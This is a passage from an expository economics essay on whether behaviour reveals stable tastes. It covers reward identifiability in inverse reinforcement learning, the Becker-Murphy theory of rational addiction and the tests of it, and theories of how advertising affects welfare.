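
The investor loses 8 by practicing now and gains 10 next week, which is worth 9 today. The net gain is 1, the same as the enthusiast gets from the practice itself. As with the chatbot scores, a gap of 1 gives a 73 percent chance, so the two accounts predict the same diary, week after week. Watching her for longer would not help tell them apart, and neither would paying her, since a payment of 1 raises the gap to 2 on either account.

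In general, let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in situation s, let s′ be the situation that follows, and let β be the weight on the next period. Two reward functions r and r̃ then produce the same behavior exactly when

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β × (expected value of Φ(s′) after action a),

for some function Φ that depends only on the situation. In words, we may add any bonus we like for being in a situation, as long as we also subtract the discounted bonus that the person can expect in the next one. Over a lifetime the later bonuses cancel, and what remains is the bonus for where she started, which she cannot change. In the example Φ is 10 when she is skilled and 0 when she is not.

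The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established this for dynamic choice models in 2002, as Kang recounts. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the corresponding result for machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and explained it with a simple count. With n situations and m actions, there are n × m rewards to find. Behavior supplies only n × (m − 1) independent numbers, because the chances of the actions in each situation add up to one. So n of the rewards are free to take any value. The pianist has four rewards and her diary yields two chances, so two of her rewards could be anything. This assumes that the observer has a perfect record of her behavior and already knows how she discounts the future and what each action leads to.

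Econometricians usually settle the matter by assuming that they know the reward for one action, the anchor, in every situation. If resting is worth 0 to the pianist whether or not she is skilled, only the first account is possible. Kang describes the anchor as "a normalization, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the patterns of behavior that the model can fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, calls it "far from innocuous". A model with a wrong anchor can fit past behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the world changes.

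Each description is right about part of the table. By Lewbel's test, the anchor is harmless for predicting what the pianist will do if someone pays her, because any anchor gives the same answer. It is not harmless for predicting what she will do if an injury stops practice from improving her playing, because the enthusiast would carry on as before while the investor would nearly stop.

Sometimes the setting includes an option whose reward researchers can plausibly fix by assumption. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialized fiction chapter by chapter and may have to pay for the next one. Readers can always quit, and the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero. This let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the present chapter from her hopes for later ones. It is less obvious which reward to fix when someone is deciding whether to take up music.

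The alternative is to watch the pianist in a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that two environments determine the reward function up to a constant, provided that it is the same in both and that her actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. A different discount rate can also be enough. If she still practices three weeks in four after her injury, she enjoys it. But it may be that no single reward function fits her behavior before and after the injury, which would count against both accounts. This would be evidence that her rewards had changed, if the observer is right about everything else in the model.

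Engineers care about this because they often want a machine to learn a task from an expert and then do it in a different setting. Rawat and Rust report an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. When researchers disabled two of its legs, a program that had learned to imitate an expert's movements failed completely. Another program, designed to separate the expert's reward from the effects of the surroundings, found a new way to crawl. The proof that this separation works requires that the effect of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action. Few people's choices meet these conditions. Someone who enjoys practicing, for example, breaks the second because the reward comes partly from the action itself.

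### Beliefs and utilities that depend on circumstances

What the pianist does also depends on what she thinks practice will achieve, and she may be wrong. In the standard theory, a person who doesn't know which of several states of the world will occur values an action a at

Σ p(s) × u(a, s),

where p(s) is the probability she gives to state s and u(a, s) is how much she would like the result in that state. An observer sees only choices, and choices depend on the products. Replace her probabilities p(s) with others, q(s), that rule out nothing she thinks possible. Then multiply each utility u(a, s) by p(s)/q(s). Every product is the same as before, so she makes the same choice from any set of options.

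A smoker who thinks cigarettes give her a 10 percent chance of heart disease, and counts the disease as a loss of 100, may be just as willing to quit as one who thinks the chance is 40 percent and counts the disease as a loss of 25. If a smoker quits after a health campaign, she may have raised her estimate of the chance, or she may have come to care more about avoiding the disease.

We can infer her beliefs from the bets she accepts only if we already know how her utility depends on her circumstances. Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if she falls ill and one that pays $25 if she stays healthy. If money is worth the same to her whether she is ill or healthy, she must think the chance of illness is 20 percent, because 0.2 × 100 equals 0.8 × 25. But if a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to her when she is ill, she must think the chance is 50 percent.

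Dynamic choice models usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption, and smoking shows why. An economist who assumed that British smokers in 1984 knew the risk to their hearts would have had to conclude that many of them did not care much about it, but the surveys suggest that most did not know about it.

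Researchers can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players choosing where to serve. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers gave a win a value of 1 and a loss a value of 0. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how likely each server thought he was to win with each kind of serve. Few activities have such a clear aim. Overall, Rawat and Rust conclude that behavior alone does not reveal rewards, beliefs and discounting together, though some predictions are the same under every combination that fits the behavior.

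All these results assume that people pursue their aims sensibly, apart from some random noise. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that an observer who also drops this assumption cannot separate what a person wants from how badly she pursues it.

### Data that would help

People who go to many concerts may go because they already loved music. But if a town gives out a year's supply of free concert tickets by lottery, the applicants who win and those who lose start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the concerts. The brand study lacks this safeguard, since people choose whether and where to move.

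If the winners still listen to more music a year after the tickets run out, exposure has changed something, but the lottery can't show what. The town could test both groups for the skill that makes music rewarding, if it had such a test. It could also compare how much each group listens to different kinds of music. If the winners have become more skilled listeners, they should listen more to demanding pieces but hardly more to simple songs, which skill makes only slightly more rewarding. If they have come to care more about music in general, they should listen more to both.

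Researchers need to ask about beliefs separately. Before each concert, the town could ask people how likely they are to enjoy it, then ask afterward how much they did. Winners who used to expect boredom but found that they enjoy concerts have learned a fact about concerts. Such answers are not choices, and people may give them carelessly, but they are evidence of whether beliefs changed, which choices alone cannot show. The tobacco study would have been more informative if the same people had reported both their beliefs and their purchases.

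A change of environment can then separate the enjoyment of an activity from its later benefits. Economists have similarly tested whether smokers look ahead by using tax rises announced in advance. But a second environment identifies the reward only if the reward is the same in both, and a change that lasts long enough to alter someone's habits may also alter her tastes. Sudden changes are less prone to this problem. If practice stops making the pianist better on Monday and she gives it up on Tuesday, her enjoyment of practicing has had little time to fade.

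## Did stable tastes predict addiction better?

Stigler and Becker asked economists to judge the assumption of stable tastes by its results, and addiction became the main test. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan with stable preferences. Stigler and Becker's 1977 analysis of heroin had only described what would follow if a user foresaw the consequences. By Becker and Murphy's definition, people also get addicted to work, music, television, religion and other people, so a theory of choice that failed for addiction would fail for a large part of life.

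### A smoker who plans ahead

In the model, a person's utility at any moment is

u(y, c, S),

where c is her present consumption of the addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is the consumption capital that her past use has built up. The function u never changes. The stock grows with use and wears off at a rate δ:

change in S = c − δS.

Someone who smokes ten cigarettes a day and loses a tenth of the stock each day will settle at a stock of 100.

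When a good is harmful, as cigarettes are, a larger stock of past smoking lowers the smoker's utility from any given amount of smoking, which is a form of tolerance. It also raises the value of one more cigarette, which economists call reinforcement. A heavy smoker can therefore feel worse than a non-smoker and still gain more from smoking a cigarette.

Reinforcement alone does not make her smoking grow, because a person who looks ahead also sees the damage mounting. In the version that Becker and Murphy solve, smoking more today leads her to smoke more later exactly when

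(σ + 2δ) × R > D.

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, R is the strength of reinforcement, and D is how quickly the harm from each added unit of stock rises as the stock grows. Impatience and a stock that wears off quickly both make addiction more likely.

As in the 1977 analysis of heroin, she counts the future harm as part of the full price of a cigarette, along with what the shop charges. This is why a price rise that she expects next year affects her smoking now. Take a smoker who plans for two years, buying c₁ packs a week this year and c₂ next year. Suppose that smoking is worth the following amounts to her, in dollars, before she pays for the cigarettes:

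this year: 16c₁ − ½c₁²

next year: 16c₂ − ½c₂² + ½c₁c₂ − 12c₁.

The term ½c₁c₂ is reinforcement, and 12c₁ is the damage from this year's smoking. A pack costs $4. One more pack this year does $12 of damage next year but adds ½c₂ dollars to her enjoyment of next year's smoking, so its full price is 4 + 12 − ½c₂. Her best plan is 8 packs this year and 16 next year, which makes the full price $8.

Now she learns that a pack will cost $7 next year. She will smoke less then, so this year's packs will add less to next year's enjoyment but do the same damage. The full price of a pack today rises to $10, although the shop still charges $4, so she cuts down at once.

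| Smoker | Price next year | Packs this year | Packs next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | $4 | 8 | 16 |
| Plans ahead and knows about the rise | $7 | 6 | 12 |
| Plans ahead but does not expect the rise | $7 | 8 | 13 |
| Ignores the future | $4 | 12 | 18 |
| Ignores the future | $7 | 12 | 15 |

Becker and Murphy proved that, apart from any effect on a person's wealth, an expected future price rise reduces her present consumption if and only if the good is addictive to her. The effect is larger the longer she has known about the rise, because she has had more time to run down the stock built up by her past consumption. Someone who ignores the future does not react until the price changes.

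### Stress, sudden quitting and taxes

When reinforcement is strong, the stock can have a tipping point. Smoking grows toward a high level above that point and dwindles to nothing below it. This would explain why most people smoke either a lot or not at all, and how a temporary shock can cause a lasting addiction. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may come home with a stock large enough to keep him using, even though he would never have started in peacetime. Becker and Murphy acknowledged that most American veterans who became addicted in Vietnam gave up drugs after their return. In their model, people end strong addictions abruptly because each reduction in use makes the next one easier.

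Stigler and Becker left open why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Becker and Murphy attributed such differences partly to experience, such as a divorce or a lost job, and partly to patience. They expected alcoholics to care more about the present and joggers more about the future. But how much a person cares about the future is itself a preference, so explaining addiction by patience gives up the 1977 claim that everyone has the same tastes. They suggested that the discount rate σ could instead reflect how few years a person has left to live. That might explain differences in patience among the old, but it does little to explain why less educated people smoke more, which Becker and Murphy attributed partly to impatience.

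The 1988 model also reversed a prediction about taxes. Stigler and Becker had expected a tax on a harmfully addictive good to reduce addicts' use only slightly. In Becker and Murphy's model, the effect of a permanent price rise grows over time, and in the long run it tends to be larger for more addictive goods. Becker and Murphy concluded that severe penalties would eventually reduce heroin use greatly. Both theories hold tastes fixed. Their predictions differ because they assume different effects of past use on a person, so a correct prediction from either theory could not be credited to stable tastes alone.

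### Cigarette prices and announced taxes

Becker and Murphy's own evidence of foresight came mostly from health warnings. They cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 percent after 11 years. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, even though young people are reputed to be impatient and the harm lay decades away. These figures count against the idea that smokers care nothing about their future health. But young men may also have smoked less because the people around them had come to disapprove of smoking.

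A price rise gives a cleaner test because it gives smokers no new information about health. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1994) used yearly cigarette sales per person in American states from 1955 to 1985. The paper estimated that if the price was 10 percent higher for a single year, sales were about 0.7 percent lower the year before and 1.5 percent lower the year after. A permanent rise of 10 percent reduced sales by about 4 percent at first and 7.5 percent in the long run. A higher cigarette tax would therefore raise considerably less extra revenue in the long run than in the short run.

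Cigarette sales fell slightly before the price rose, and this is the evidence that smokers looked ahead. But the fall shows foresight only if smokers knew what cigarettes would cost a year later, which is doubtful for most price changes.

In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi dealt with this problem by studying tax rises that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. Sales are a poor guide to smoking in those months, because people stock up before the price rises. Gruber and Kőszegi therefore also used birth records, which report whether mothers smoked during pregnancy. Sales went up before the taxes took effect, but smoking among pregnant women went down, as expected if smokers look ahead. However, pregnant women have unusually strong reasons to cut down, so other smokers may react less.

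Foresight also seems to vary between people. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) estimated demand for cigarettes separately by age and education, and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically. This fits badly with Becker and Murphy's use of young men as evidence that smokers look ahead.

### The test that found milk addictive

Most studies, including the 1994 study of American states, have used the same equation to test for rational addiction:

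consumption this year = k + a × (consumption last year) + b × (price this year) + d × (consumption next year).

If a is positive, past use increases present use. If d is positive, people supposedly consume more now because they expect to consume more later. The smoker in the example does this, since her best plan is always to smoke half as much this year as she will next year.

But consumption of almost anything resembles both last year's and next year's, whether or not anyone plans ahead. Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the equation to Canadian figures for milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive, milk even more so than cigarettes. They then ran the same test on simulated consumers who had no addiction. The test tended to indicate addiction when consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices resulted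 from demand. They concluded that researchers often cannot use yearly totals to distinguish rational addiction from consumption that changes slowly.

This result weakens the evidence from studies that used the equation, but it does not show that smokers lack foresight. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, attribute the result to the equation's use of next year's consumption. They replaced that term with next year's price, which should not affect the consumption of people who ignore the future, and reanalyzed the same Canadian data.

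| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Milk | 0.77 | −0.48 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | −0.63 | 0.14 (not significant) |

On these figures, people smoke about 1.4 percent less this year if the price will be 10 percent higher next year. Cigarettes pass the test and the three foods fail it, as common sense would suggest.

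The test separates cigarettes from milk less clearly than the verdict suggests. The estimate for milk is twice the size of the one for cigarettes, and milk fails only because its estimate is imprecise. Dragone and Raggi count an effect in either direction as evidence of foresight, since buyers may stock up before a price rise, though few people can store milk for a year. If they had required the negative effect that Becker and Murphy's model predicts, milk would have failed more clearly. Next year's price also seems to matter more to smokers than this year's, which is a little odd. The estimate for next year may partly reflect prices that smokers expect further ahead.

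### An experiment with soap

An experiment avoids many of these problems because researchers can decide at random who expects a change. *Habit Formation and Rational Addiction* (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on handwashing in rural West Bengal. In that setting, 57 percent of households said, without prompting, that they did not wash with soap because they lacked the habit. The researchers gave households soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. Some households also received reports on how often they washed, and some earned tickets for washing, which they could exchange for household goods.

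Households that received reports washed 23 percent more than those with only a dispenser, and adding tickets raised washing by another 25 percent. Both groups kept washing more after the reports and tickets stopped. To test for foresight, the researchers told some households two months in advance that monitoring would begin. These households washed 39 percent more than households that did not expect monitoring, and the difference grew as the start date approached. The published version (Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that people anticipate their own habits.

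Other households learned in advance that their tickets would triple in value, and they did not wash more while they waited. The model can explain this apparent failure, because a future reward affects washing now only if it will change how much people wash later, and tripling the tickets raised washing by only 8 percent once it took effect.

The size of the response to future monitoring is harder to explain. If people wash now only to prepare for washing more later, expecting the reports should usually have a smaller effect than receiving them, but the effect was 39 percent for expecting them and 23 percent for receiving them. The announcement may also have reminded people to wash. It probably did not make washing seem more valuable to them, since the researchers told every household that monitoring was possible and a lottery would decide who got it.

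### Rogeberg's objection

Even perfect tests would show only that people react to what they expect, and the theory assumes much more than that. The Norwegian economist Ole Rogeberg thinks his colleagues accepted the rest without evidence. *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (Rogeberg, 2004) describes the theory taken literally. A person deciding whether to smoke heroin or turn on the television knows exactly how each choice will affect her various stocks. She also knows future prices, social norms and regulations, and has worked out the best plan for the rest of her life. Rogeberg called the theory "pretty silly" in a message that Gelman (2009) published on his blog.

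His more serious complaint is that economists often defend such assumptions with a plausible story that supports only a weaker claim. For example, surveys showing that smokers know cigarettes are bad for them would support the idea that smokers think about the future at all, but not that they can calculate how today's cigarette will affect their enjoyment of cigarettes in ten years. Rogeberg also lists the patterns that versions of the theory have produced, including rising, falling, cyclical and chaotic use, and sudden and gradual quitting. He argues that if an economist can reproduce any pattern by choosing suitable assumptions, reproducing the pattern of real addiction does not explain it.

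Defenders of such theories usually reply that assumptions do not have to be realistic. Milton Friedman, another Chicago economist, argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, so it is enough that people behave as if they had made the calculation. Becker and Murphy described their concept of rationality as weak, because it allows people to care very little about the future. Becker wrote in 1996 that no approach based on culture, biology or psychology came close to explaining as much.

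Friedman's argument is a good defense of a forecast, but Rogeberg answers that Becker and Murphy also claimed to explain addiction and to know what is good for addicts. When critics said that real addicts are miserable, Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because they are unhappy. They added that addicts would be "even more unhappy" if someone prevented them from using the drug, as Stigler and Becker had argued about heroin users with foresight. This does not follow if addicts only behave as if they had chosen their best option, and Rogeberg notes that Friedman himself warned against drawing conclusions about welfare from a theory that merely predicts well.

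A year later, Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005), in *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, conceded that theories with plainly false assumptions can help economists organize facts and reason from them, if the conclusions depend only on those facts. By this standard, a finance ministry could use the cigarette estimates to predict tax revenue, but it could not use the model to decide that smokers need no help in quitting. Yet according to Røgeberg (2020), in *Addiction Classics*, the theory implies that addiction calls for no more government attention than any other consumer choice.

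### Foresight and stability

Becker and Murphy contrasted their theory with models of habit by Pollak and von Weizsäcker, in which consumption changes people's tastes and people do not foresee this. Evidence that smokers react to future prices counts against these models' assumption that people do not look ahead. It does not count against the assumption that tastes change, because someone who foresees a change in her own tastes will react to future prices too.

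The smoker with a two-year plan shows why. We can rewrite the value of next year's smoking as

(16 + ½c₁) × c₂ − ½c₂² − 12c₁

and call 16 + ½c₁ her taste for cigarettes next year. Each pack she smokes now then increases that taste. If she knows this, and counts next year's pleasures at the value they will have for her then, she makes the same choices as before in every row of the table. Dragone and Raggi in fact describe looking ahead as considering "how current behavior will affect future preferences", although the theory they are testing is supposed to keep preferences stable.

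Next year's price can affect how much she smokes this year even if she only partly accepts her later taste. Suppose she gives this year's taste and next year's equal weight when she plans, but knows she will follow the new taste next year. She then smokes 3 packs a week this year, or 2¼ if she knows the price will rise. In this example, next year's price affects this year's smoking as long as she gives the later taste any weight.

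A failed test would not have shown that tastes change, either. A person with a fixed utility function could discount the future so heavily that she ignored it, and therefore not react to the announcement of a future tax. Becker and Murphy accepted that such a person could exist, although they wondered whether to call her rational.

Becker and Murphy anticipated the complaint that their theory differed only in language from theories of changing preferences. They replied that in many of those theories, different personalities compete for control of a person's behavior. The one that wants to quit drinking might join Alcoholics Anonymous while it is in charge, to weaken the one that wants to drink. In their model, present and future behavior belong to a single plan. This is a real difference, but seeing someone join a group does not show which account is right, because their model also allows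 people to spend money on reducing the stock built up by past consumption.

A smoker's willingness to pay for a limit on her own choices would be better evidence. The smoker who gives equal weight to both tastes would like to smoke 12¾ packs a week next year but expects to smoke 13½, so she would pay something for a rule that held her to 12¾. A smoker with one fixed ranking and a consistent plan would pay nothing, because she already expects to do what she now thinks best. But present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate, could also create a demand for limits. Gruber and Kőszegi added present bias to the model, and Dragone and Raggi note that the resulting reactions to announced taxes are too similar to the original model's to tell the two models apart clearly.

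## Does persuasion change tastes or beliefs?

Stigler and Becker thought advertising was perhaps the most important class of cases in which economists appeal to changing tastes. It differs from addiction and habit because an advertiser spends money to change what other people buy. If advertising works by changing what people want, an economist who assumes that tastes are fixed will miss how it works.

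### Wants that producers create

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If he had no part in raising the demons, we should applaud anyone who found him shirts and squash. But if he raised them himself, and satisfying his passions stirred the demons up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

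Galbraith thought that producers in rich economies use advertising and salesmanship to create the wants that their goods then satisfy. In *The Mythology of Affluence*, Lipton quotes Galbraith's central premise: "If the individual's wants are urgent they must be original with himself." Galbraith concluded that producing more private goods was no longer urgent and that a rich society should spend more on public services.

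Friedrich Hayek, in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), agreed that most wants do not originate with the people who have them, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn to want things by seeing others enjoy them. Nobody felt a need for novels before someone wrote one, and schools try to create a taste for literature in children. Hayek did not think his own taste for Jane Austen was unimportant just because he had acquired it.

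Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but so do the others, and people also learn from their neighbors. He accepted that Galbraith's conclusion would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine consumers' wants.

Hayek's reply shows that a want can be important even if someone else created it, but not that every such want was worth creating. Someone who has come to love novels seems better off than if she had never heard of them, while the man with the demons is at best as well off as he was before they came. Hayek and Galbraith agreed that other people shape our tastes, but Stigler and Becker rejected this account of advertising.

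### Advertising as a lower shadow price

Stigler and Becker argued that advertising changes what people know, or think they know, about a product. Someone who doesn't know that berries contain vitamin C, for example, won't eat them to prevent scurvy.

In their model, a household produces a commodity from a single product:

Z = g × x.

Here x is the number of units of the product, Z is the amount of the commodity, and g is how much of the commodity each unit yields. The firm's advertising raises g, which also depends on the household's education and on other things, such as rival firms' advertising. One more unit of the commodity costs the household the product's price divided by g, so

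price of the product = price of the commodity × g.

Suppose health costs $10 a unit from other sources and a bottle of tonic yields one unit, so the bottle sells for $10. A campaign then raises g from 1 to 1.5. At the old price, a unit of health from the tonic would cost only $6.67, and everyone would want the tonic. The firm can therefore raise its price to $15, which again makes the tonic cost $10 per unit of health. If the firm sells 1,000 bottles a week and the campaign costs $3,000 a week, its weekly profit rises by $2,000.

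The tonic maker has a reason to advertise, even though it competes with every other source of health. Economists had usually assumed that firms in perfectly competitive markets have no such reason, because buyers know everything about the products and each firm can already sell all it wants at the market price.

Stigler and Becker insisted that this was "more than a simple change in language", and their model restricts what advertising can do. A household that gets more health from each bottle needs fewer bottles for the same health, just as a skilled listener needs fewer hours for the same appreciation. At a fixed price per bottle, a 1 percent rise in g, the health from each bottle, changes purchases by about ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity of demand. Purchases rise by 1 percent if the elasticity is 2, and fall by half a percent if it is 0.5. An ad that increased sales of a product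 with inelastic demand would therefore count against this version of the model, whereas an economist who says that ads change tastes could explain either a rise or a fall.

The model also implies that competition can encourage advertising. If a firm holds its output fixed, a 1 percent rise in g lets it raise its price by 1 − 1/ε percent. The increase is 0.5 percent when the elasticity ε is 2, 0.8 percent when it is 5, and 1 percent when the firm has many perfect substitutes. Stigler and Becker noted that the result could fail if firms in more competitive markets find it harder to make their products stand out.

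### True reports and successful lies

Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more of the commodity from each unit of the product, so their model also covers false ads.

| | The ad is true | The ad is false |
|---|---|---|
| Health she expects from a bottle | 1.5 units | 1.5 units |
| Health she gets from a bottle | 1.5 units | 1 unit |
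| Price of a bottle | $15 | $15 |
| Price she thinks she pays for a unit of health | $10 | $10 |
| Price she actually pays for a unit of health | $10 | $15 |

A household that believes the ad buys the same amount whether the ad is true or false, so one value of g is enough to predict sales. But if the ad is false, the household loses $5 on every bottle compared with getting the same health elsewhere. In Stigler and Becker's terms, a true report and a successful lie both lower the shadow price and so make the household better off.

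An economist can fix this while keeping tastes stable by using one value of g for what the household expects and another for what it gets. She can then work out how much the lie harms the household without choosing between an old taste and a new one, because the household wants health as much as it always did. Describing advertising in terms of beliefs has this advantage only if the economist keeps the two values separate.

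For some commodities, it is hard to say what the second value would be. Stigler and Becker's example was jewelry that adds to the wearer's social prestige. If a campaign convinces everyone that a bracelet is prestigious, it becomes prestigious, and the buyer gets what she paid for. A tonic, by contrast, does not become healthier because people believe in it, beyond any placebo effect.

Stigler and Becker also doubted that economists could sort ads into informative and persuasive ones by their content. A truthful offer to sell a dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive. A boast that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with the company's machine gun is absurd, but it contains the information that machine guns did not exist in 1814. They concluded that any difference must lie in an ad's purpose or effect.

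One way to test how the ad worked is to correct the belief. Suppose a doctor the buyer trusts tells her that a bottle yields only one unit of health. If she will then pay no more than $10, the ad probably worked by changing her beliefs about her health. If she accepts the doctor's figure and would still pay $15, the ad must also have worked in some other way.

Even an ad with no factual content may affect beliefs. The economist Phillip Nelson argued, as Bagwell (2003) recounts in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, that efficient firms gain most from extra customers, so a large advertising budget suggests that a firm offers good value. In experiments that Bagwell cites, people expected better quality from a heavily advertised product, unless the spending looked so high that they suspected the firm was desperate. But Bagwell found no strong evidence that heavily advertised products are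 generally better, so the belief may often be wrong.

### Ads as goods that people consume

Many ads, such as those for soft drinks or jeans, contain hardly any information. Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, explained their effect without changing either tastes or beliefs. They treated the ad itself as something people consume, and put it in a fixed utility function alongside the product:

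utility = U(ads, advertised product, everything else).

An ad is a complement to the product, which means that seeing the ad raises the value of an additional unit of the product. Murphy compared this to movies and popcorn. Movies make people want popcorn, but economists don't usually say that a movie has changed anyone's tastes. Becker and Murphy also asked why ads should count as "taste shifters" when expensive cars and opera tickets do not, since people respond to social pressure when they buy those too.

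An ad can increase demand without making people better off. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to replace her shoes with a new $40 pair, and we can measure her utility in dollars.

| | Utility if she keeps the old shoes | Utility of the new shoes before paying | Extra value of buying | Her choice | Utility after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0 | 30 | 30 | Keeps the old pair | 0 |
| An ad that makes the new shoes glamorous | 0 | 50 | 50 | Buys | 10 |
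| An ad that makes her old shoes look shabby | −20 | 30 | 50 | Buys | −10 |

Both ads add 20 to the value of buying, so at any given price she would make the same purchases whichever ad she saw. But she gains 10 from the first ad and loses 10 from the second. The second ad is much like Galbraith's demons, since the seller created a discontent and then sold her the remedy, although her utility function never changed.

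Becker and Murphy judge whether an ad raises or lowers people's utility by asking whether they would pay to see it or would have to be paid to watch it. Suppose a viewer would pay up to $10 to see one ad and up to $10 to avoid another. A television channel could still get her to watch the second ad by showing it with a program worth $15 to her, so that the program compensates her for the ad. Becker and Murphy concluded that television and radio ads tend to lower viewers' utility, and they mentioned ads that make people anxious, envious or guilty.

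Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, therefore argued that the model supports Galbraith in most respects. Most of what we think of as advertising turns out to be a "bad", which people accept only in exchange for something else. A billboard gives passersby nothing in exchange, so Quiggin thought its owner should in principle pay them or, failing that, pay a tax. Bagwell likewise points out that someone who dislikes an ad on a passing bus can't avoid seeing it.

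Quiggin also notes that the 1993 model assumes fully informed consumers, which rules out informative advertising. This assumption also rules out successful lies. The 1977 model includes lies but does not distinguish them from true reports.

The test of what people would pay also works only if they know how an ad will affect them. Someone who expects a harmless minute of pictures may watch the second ad without asking to be paid, because she hasn't considered how it will change the way she sees her old shoes.

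Bagwell adds that the theory may rule out few patterns in the data, because its predictions depend on assumptions about utility functions, which nobody observes. As evidence for the theory, Becker and Murphy cited a study by psychologists that found people paid more attention to ads for a car after buying it. This makes sense if the car and the ads are complements, but people might also read the ads to reassure themselves that they chose well.

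### Judging ads by the tastes before and after

Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, accepted that advertising changes tastes and asked whether firms do too much of it. Whether the music lover's change was good depended on whether we judged it by the old tastes or the new ones. But Dixit and Norman found that when advertising raises prices, there can be too much of it by either standard, even if we count the firm's profit as a benefit to society.

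Suppose a monopolist sells 1,000 scarves a week at $10. A little more advertising allows it to charge $10.10, and its weekly profit rises by $60 after it has paid for the ads. The people who were already buying the 1,000 scarves now pay $100 more for them. Adding the firm's gain to the buyers' loss gives a net loss of $40. In general, for a small campaign,

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (original sales × rise in price).

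The firm also sells a few more scarves, but these hardly affect the result, because by either taste each is worth only about its price to the buyer. The new taste also makes the original 1,000 scarves more valuable, but Dixit and Norman used the same taste to score the weeks before and after the campaign, so this extra value appears in both weeks and cancels out.

A monopolist keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to its profit. If advertising raises the price, the last few ads reduce welfare, so there is too much advertising whether welfare is judged by consumers' tastes before the advertising or after it.

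According to Bagwell, Fisher and McGowan objected that buyers may enjoy a product more when the firm advertises it. If the campaign makes each of the original scarves worth 15 cents more to its owner, the buyers gain $150 that Dixit and Norman's calculation leaves out.

| What the ads did | Change in profit | Higher payments by existing buyers | Added enjoyment | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
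| Changed tastes, with either taste as a fixed standard | +$60 | −$100 | Not counted | −$40 |
| Made the scarves more enjoyable, with tastes fixed | +$60 | −$100 | +$150 | +$110 |

Sales, prices and profits are the same in both rows. The disagreement is over whether the ads changed the standard or gave people more of what they already wanted. If ads add to enjoyment without raising the price, a monopolist will advertise too little, because it can't collect all the benefit its buyers receive.

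Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, objected that the result fails with more than one consumer, even if we judge only by the new tastes. Suppose someone who had never heard of the scarf sees the ad and finds it worth $30 to her. She gains about $20 by buying one, so we can't value the extra sales at only their price. Dixit and Norman's case against monopoly advertising also assumes that advertising raises prices, and Bagwell finds mixed evidence on whether it does.

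Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* (2011), describes a case in which a buyer loses by any ordinary standard. To put numbers on his example, suppose a seller has 10 apples and a buyer has 10 oranges. They trade one for one, and each ends up with 5 of both. If the seller instead uses up one apple on promotion, and this persuades the buyer to give 1.5 oranges for each apple, the seller trades 4.5 of his remaining 9 apples for 6.75 oranges. The buyer ends up with 4.5 apples and 3.25 oranges, less of both than without the promotion.

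This is not a gain for the buyer under any taste that values having more fruit. Becker and Murphy could still say that the promotion made each apple more enjoyable, but they would need evidence of that, because the trade alone doesn't show it.

### What a photograph is worth in interest

In *What's Advertising Content Worth?*, Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of ads in an experiment with a South African lender. The lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients and randomly varied the monthly interest rate and the content of the letter. Some letters had a photograph of a smiling man or woman. Some showed four example loans and some only one. Some suggested a use for the money, and some compared the lender's rate with a competitor's higher one.

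On average, 8.5 percent of clients applied before the deadline, and each cut of one percentage point in the monthly rate raised this share by about 0.3 percentage points. The researchers divided each feature's effect by the effect of the interest rate to find the rate cut that would have brought in as many additional applicants.

| Change to the offer | Change in the share who applied | Rate cut with the same effect |
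|---|---|---|
| One example loan instead of four | +0.68 points | 2.3 points |
| No particular use suggested | +0.59 points | 2.0 points |
| Photograph of a woman instead of a man | +0.57 points | 2.0 points |
| Comparison with a competitor's rate | No clear effect | – |
| About two more weeks to reply | +3 points | About 10 points |

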